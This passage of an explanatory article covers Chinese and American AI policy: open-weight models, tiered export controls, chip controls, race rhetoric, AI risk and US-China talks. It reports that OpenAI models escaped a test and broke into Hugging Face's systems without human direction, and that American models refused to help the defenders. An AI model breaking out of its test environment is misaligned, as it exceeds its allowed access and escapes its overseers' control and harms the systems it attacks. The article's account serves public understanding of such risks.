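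Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked for decades in American national security, disputes the part about skill and resources. In Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast with Webster recorded that July, Nguyen said that sophisticated attacks no longer require a state's resources, and that criminals can adopt new tools faster than defenders can protect all their systems. Webster pointed to a benefit for defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that month, Hugging Face's staff reportedly found that American models refused to help with the response, and used a Chinese open model instead. This one case doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. But if Nguyen is right that sophisticated attacks no longer require a state's resources, Beijing may reach Webster's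 threshold sooner than Webster expected.

The third hypothesis concerns biological and chemical weapons. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might alarm China's leaders into action, but Webster doubted that they would have to ban open release. Developers can keep dangerous information out of the training data or train a model to refuse certain requests, and Chinese rules already cover several stages of development. He did not address whether such measures are enough, and argued only that officials might think so. The question is important for open-weight models because a developer cannot recall one if its safeguards turn out to be weak.

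His last hypothesis was that China benefits from being slightly behind. People in Silicon Valley commonly put the best open Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would therefore probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to block a release or require specific safeguards. He had heard the same argument in Shanghai in 2025, and had told Hendrix then that it assumed a single path of progress, an idea he called "insane". If Chinese developers are taking a different route in some areas, the Americans may not encounter every danger first. Six months also gives officials little time to learn of an incident, understand it and write a rule.

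Companies may also close their models for their own reasons. In 2026, Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers. Webster thought it probably did so to support its large cloud business. With Qwen 3.8, the company resumed publishing the weights of its top models but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

Webster ended by questioning whether the absence of a ban was puzzling. It would puzzle only someone who had reason to expect a ban, and he admitted that he could have such expectations himself. A former professor of his had compared American scholars' long search for why China had not become a democracy to waiting for Godot. Webster suggested studying how Chinese politics works rather than how it does not. The warning is fair, but in this case officials were already discussing restrictions.

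### Tiered controls and the October 2026 draft

Four days before Webster's article, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published a more definite forecast, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). It argued that China was converging on graded controls. Its clearest example was a proposal Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Under his proposal, developers of basic open-source technology would only file a notice with regulators. Advanced technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security.

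Cheung and Wang also cited a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. They acknowledged that tiering was still mostly being discussed by legal scholars and state media. They also described a benefit missing from Webster's account, which is that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Open weights therefore serve security as well as development, which makes it harder to treat the decision as a trade-off between the two.

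Two months later, on 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal is part of a wider revision that would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, some of them in biomedicine and solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The AI controls focus on top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that they would ban exports of technology for generating malicious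 code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws.

The draft has wide exemptions. Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, but an unreleased model is not public, so the government would probably have a say in whether a company can publish one. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it published the draft, according to AsiaOne. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account linked to state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad.

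Cheung and Wang came closer to predicting the form of these controls. The draft sorts technology into what companies may export freely, what needs a licence and what they may not export at all, much as Chen had suggested. Webster was right that officials would try to keep open release alive, and the ministry named malicious software among its reasons, which fits the hypothesis he took most seriously. But his hypotheses all concern harm from a model's use or behaviour, while AsiaOne also attributes the draft to competition with Washington. The exemption for online services would make sense if the government wanted to keep valuable technology from a rival, since companies could sell access to a model without exporting the model itself. It would also make sense as a precaution against misuse, since a company that hosts a model can refuse requests and cut off users. The draft alone does not show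 which motive weighed more.

Webster had not ruled out such a change. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt et al., 2025) warned that there was "no guarantee" of continued state support for open models, and in July 2026 Webster told Hendrix that he "wouldn't bet on it going forever".

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan and WAICO

China also presents its openness as a service to other countries. Premier Li Qiang effectively announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at WAIC in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan. The Chinese plan favours the United Nations, help for developing countries and an international platform for sharing data. Webster, who was at the conference, noticed that it proposed a "multi-stakeholder" model, which gives a role to companies and other groups, whereas Chinese diplomats had traditionally wanted governments alone to run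 the internet. He also noticed that it called for technology to be open and controllable, and told Hendrix he could not see how it could be both. He called much of the plan "vibes-based" because it committed China to nothing specific and no other government had signed it.

He thinks such initiatives need both a "genuine" and a "cynical" reading, and that people in Washington usually hear only the cynical one. In the genuine reading, Chinese leaders are proud of their country's development and want others to share in it. In the cynical reading, they want to sell products, gain influence and displace both the United States and governments that respect human rights. China's preference for the United Nations can also be read both ways, since every country belongs to it and China has a veto in its Security Council.

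Webster applied both to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and which 29 countries had joined by July 2026. It is to be based in Shanghai, share the benefits of AI and develop international rules. He told Hendrix that the list of members was almost a "negative space" of America's partners, with no group of NATO allies on it. He thought two rival clubs might both do some good for development, but he did not think either could manage the risks of advanced AI unless China and the United States both took part in some way, perhaps through parallel measures instead of a shared agreement.

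Critics put more weight on influence. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that a country that sets the standards gives its own companies an advantage. If other countries adopt Chinese rules, Chinese developers will sell there more easily, and American ones will face higher costs and political dilemmas. They add that Chinese standards carry the party's priorities. For instance, a safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in international rule-making instead of leaving it to Beijing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* likewise argues that China aims to build an alternative set of institutions.

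Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from Zhang Huibin, a law professor in China whom Cheung and Wang quote. He wrote in June 2026 that countries which accept Chinese open models will "naturally accept" their technical standards and norms, and he recommended this approach as more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Zhang does not speak for the government, however, and his argument does not refute the view that China's generosity is genuine, because Webster never claimed that generosity and self-interest exclude each other. A better test would be what WAICO asks of its members in return for its help, but when Webster spoke in late July the organisation had still not released the document that the 29 countries had signed.

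## What does he say about the AI race, US chip controls and the dangers of AI?

Webster thinks that calling AI a race against China, as American politicians often do, means little unless someone says what the race is for. "It's a race to do what?" he asked Hendrix in July 2026. People who talk this way often have AGI or superintelligence in mind as the goal, but he considers both ideas too vague to show who is ahead.

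### Who leads at what

Webster tried to work out what the American lead consists of. If the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one on some measure, there should be a few tasks people can do today only with the American model. But there are also things people can do only with a strong open-weight model, such as running it inside their own network, where the developer can't watch or stop them. Webster said that no American lab offered a downloadable model so close to the best, so China had a lead too. Some jobs will also go better with Moonshot's Kimi than with Anthropic's Claude simply because the user can afford Kimi.

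China's lead in open-weight models is less secure than the American lead in the most capable models. An American lab could end China's lead by publishing the weights of a top model, but a Chinese lab that is short of chips cannot catch up just by deciding to. Webster's example describes what users could get in July 2026, not what each country's developers could build.

He also rejects the argument that a country must stay ahead in AI to stop its rival from using AI against it. He called the argument a "strategic miss" because the United States and China have for years been able to do each other enormous damage by hacking. The main danger that better models add is from criminals, terrorists and others who could not do such damage before, and who threaten both countries. Nguyen, who was on the same podcast, agreed that a race needs a stated outcome. He would welcome one to cure cancer or achieve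 nuclear fusion, but did not want the United States to beat China at domestic surveillance.

Webster accepts one version of the race. In August 2025 he told Hendrix that the two militaries were building forces to fight each other if necessary. If a sudden leap in AI were coming, he said, the Pentagon would reasonably want it to happen in the United States, but he called expecting one "a big bet". Much of his disagreement with people who believe in a single race depends on that forecast. Countries can lead in different things for years if AI improves steadily, but if one developer builds a system that rapidly improves its own successors, being six months ahead could matter more than everything else.

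### The American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on the cover. Webster saw some similarities to China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. Both encouraged open models and the use of AI in industry, and neither settled when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly. But he thought the American plan was about beating China and dominating the world. A year later he paraphrased its message to other countries as "You shall buy our stuff, and by the way, follow our rules."

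His main complaint was that the plan sought to capture the economic value of AI and any military advantage but gave too little attention to harms that the Biden administration had identified, from catastrophic accidents to discrimination. He also saw a problem for anyone who fears an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Other countries can restrict what American companies do on their territory, but they cannot contain a danger that develops in the United States if Washington does not regulate those companies.

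The plan also called for AI systems to be "objective" while opposing material on diversity, equity and inclusion. Its vague wording reminded Webster of the Chinese laws he had spent years translating. He called the American demand political censorship and thought it should be illegal, though he added that he is not a lawyer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the American demand was aimed at companies selling models to the federal government, while the Chinese rules cover chatbots offered to the public.

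He was harsher about the idea that AI from OpenAI or Anthropic would be democratic because it was American, calling that idea "completely nuts". People who hope for a democratic superintelligence also assume that its developers would stay in control of it, which many AI safety researchers doubt.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had raised a similar concern at a congressional hearing that April. He predicted that every American would have the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone within five to ten years, and asked what would happen if that Einstein were Chinese. Webster thought the question was partly xenophobic, and said the model's origin would not matter for mathematics or programming. But he accepted that it matters when a government that censors political speech has its "thumb on the scale".

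Even with that concession, there is still a better argument than the slogan about democratic AI. Courts, journalists and voters can expose and correct what American companies do, and Chinese companies face much less of this. Webster's comments in 2026 complicate the contrast but don't remove it. He said that the Chinese government can stop its companies from doing almost anything, while Americans have to worry about which companies are capturing a government that has not decided what it wants.

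### Chip controls

Webster describes how US chip controls have affected China, but in his 2025 and 2026 interviews and his August 2026 article he does not call for keeping or repealing them. He told Hendrix that Chinese companies could not buy the most expensive chips, so they could not compete with American companies to build the largest data centres and were investing in other things instead. He said those investments may turn out to be more productive on average if enormous computing power does not decide the contest. In 2026 he also gave the shortage of chips as one reason Chinese start-ups publish their models.

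Neither point implies that the controls have failed, since both depend on chips being scarce in China. Supporters of the controls think that computing power will be decisive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the computing power needed for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country needs very good chips in very large numbers. According to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million on the American side, at least 43 times as many. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint.

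Critics of the chip controls often say the controls only encourage China to build its own chip industry. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) replies that China has put billions of dollars into that industry through a state fund since 2014, long before the controls. Webster would not dispute that history, but he also testified in 2018 that outside pressure could make China more determined in the effort.

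The H200, an older Nvidia chip that President Trump approved for sale to China, offers a partial test of that claim. It is about six times as powerful as the best chip Chinese companies could legally buy before, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said China did not plan to make anything as good for two years. Yet the Chinese government held up purchases. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said China's top AI companies wanted the chips, while security officials feared deeper dependence on the United States. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,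 Bessent says* (2026).

China's government is turning away chips that the country cannot yet make, much as Webster predicted. But Chinese companies lose computing power as a result, so supporters of the controls need not regret China's decision.

Paul Triolo, who translated the 2017 AI plan with Webster, is more openly critical. He wrote in the same DigiChina forum that both governments had gone too far in using supply chains as weapons. Each new control invites retaliation, such as Chinese limits on rare earths, and American companies are caught between the two governments.

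People in Silicon Valley think the best open Chinese models are only about six months behind the best American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the chip figures. Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have computing power beyond Huawei's yearly output, because they have also legally bought weaker Nvidia chips and rented capacity in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips in those foreign data centres too. Chinese developers should now fall further behind if rented capacity has kept them close, but the new restrictions will matter less if they have kept up mainly by using chips more efficiently.

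### Restricting Chinese models

Chip controls do not stop Americans from using Chinese models, and by July 2026 officials in Washington were discussing how to prevent that use. Webster listed the tools mentioned in news reports and official statements. Most apply to companies and transactions, not to the model files.

| Tool | What it could do | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Restrict American exports to a Chinese developer | Mostly covers what Americans sell to the company, not what they download from it |
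| Rules on information and communications technology | Ban transactions with a Chinese provider | May not reach a model on the user's own machines |
| The law used against TikTok | Make app stores remove an app | Users can get model files elsewhere |
| Financial sanctions | Forbid business with the developer | Would deter companies, but not someone running a model in a garage |
| Official warnings | Discourage use on security grounds | Bind nobody |

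Webster told Hendrix that he saw two basic arguments for acting against open-weight models. One is that any open-weight model becomes too dangerous once it is capable enough, whoever made it. He considers this position principled and thinks the risk is real, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because cheap open models threaten their revenue. The other argument is that only Chinese open-weight models should be removed, which he called "explicitly competitive". Almost everyone he met around San Francisco believed that AI was a financial bubble that would burst. It frustrated him that Americans could not discuss the risks and benefits of open models without also asking whether someone was trying to protect the value of start-ups.

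On the day of the interview, American AI firms published a letter about open models that Hendrix saw as an attempt to influence the administration. Nguyen thought much of industry wanted open models as a counterweight to the three leading labs because it feared they would use its data to take over its business.

Webster's division is too neat in one respect, because someone can have safety reasons for worrying about Chinese models in particular, such as the jailbreaking tests cited in *Beyond DeepSeek*. In November 2026 Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, though he was also arguing for keeping the American lead. Such evidence could justify restricting a particular model but not banning models by nationality, since an American model with equally weak safeguards would be just as dangerous. A ban on use in the United States would also do little to stop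 criminals elsewhere from using the models.

### How dangerous does he think AI is?

In August 2025 Webster described himself as "quite agnostic" about whether existential risk from AI is a serious issue. He divided the larger worries into two groups. The first included the scenario associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence escapes and kills everyone because it does not care about people. Webster called this "fun sci-fi stuff" that did not need to be taken very seriously, partly because such events are not very predictable. The second group was AI that makes existing dangers worse. People with moderate skill and resources might use it to produce harmful biological material or automate hacking. He took these dangers seriously and had a hunch that China and the United States were both paying reasonable attention to them.

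Calling a danger science fiction is hard to reconcile with being agnostic about it, and an event that is hard to predict is not necessarily unlikely. Webster's doubts about the technology were a better reason for skepticism about the danger. He questioned whether intelligence is computational, did not expect Schmidt's pocket Einstein, and called language models "text extrusion machines", though possibly very capable ones.

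Mathematical results from November 2026 have weakened that reason. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI also released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation. These results make it much harder to dismiss superintelligence on the ground that language models cannot reason well enough, though they don't show that an AI system would escape human control or want to harm anyone. They also suggest that the tasks only the most advanced models can do may be few but very important, which would make the American lead matter more than Webster's example implied.

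Webster's distinction between misuse, which he considered realistic, and escape, which he considered imaginary, has also become less clear. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems without a human attacker directing them. Webster had listed hacking as a realistic danger, but he was thinking of people misusing a model, and in this case OpenAI lost control of its own models. A break-in at one company is still far from a threat to humanity, and Webster told Hendrix that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge the details.

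Nguyen was less surprised and more alarmed. He had written in May that cybersecurity rested on three assumptions: that sophisticated attacks would stay expensive, that identity checks designed for people would work for whatever came next, and that a person would remain involved in important decisions. Three events had now cast doubt on them: Anthropic had disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude, then announced Mythos, and now OpenAI's models had escaped. Nguyen had expected something like the third event, but from a criminal group. He rejected suggestions that OpenAI was exaggerating the incident to advertise its models, and thought more serious cases could emerge within months. His remedies included stronger barriers around models during tests and monitoring that lets staff notice a failure and intervene.

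### Talks between the United States and China

Webster sees an obvious reason for the two governments to talk, because criminals and terrorists threaten both countries. In early 2024, he and Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, proposed an agenda for such talks. Joe Biden and Xi had announced a channel for talks on AI the previous November. The White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only a dialogue.

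In Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, Webster and Hass warned that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse, so officials had to choose specific problems. They suggested several:

- The two militaries should develop common expectations about testing AI systems before using them, and agree that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons.
- Experts should develop standards for sharing data on subjects such as climate and disease without exposing sensitive information.
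- The countries should make their methods of labelling AI-generated material compatible.

They wanted to keep some disputes out of the talks. Chinese officials would want to discuss chip controls, but the Biden administration was so committed to the controls that this would be a "nonstarter". American criticism of Chinese surveillance, however justified, would also achieve nothing. Without such limits, the meetings could become a "ritual airing of grievances".

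Much of this proved correct. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but the broader talks went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. They too would leave export controls out of the talks, and they want each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts "devolved into energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes.

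By July 2026 Webster was also recommending an approach that needs less trust, which Matt Sheehan calls "AI Safety in Parallel." Each country takes its own measures against shared risks and learns from the other through contact such as Track 2 dialogues and meetings between labs. Webster admitted he was endorsing an essay he had not yet read. Nguyen, who had worked on US–China cyber talks for more than a decade, doubted that the governments would agree to anything significant until a major incident forced them to.

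China and the United States agreed to somewhat more than Nguyen expected, though not yet to anything binding on developers. Trump and Xi decided in May to start an official dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the dialogue during trade negotiations makes it harder to follow Webster and Hass's advice to keep AI safety separate from arguments about chips and tariffs.

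Later that month the two leaders met at the White House and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

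Terminology is also a problem again. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Webster had complained a year earlier that even Americans could not agree on what that term meant. Gilad Abiri used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article on what the two countries should discuss next.

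Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, which extends the principle beyond nuclear weapons. This American account is worth comparing with the Chinese one, because descriptions of the 2023 agreement differed. The leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Five days after the meeting, Caixin still listed the next session of the AI dialogue as due in November. Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.
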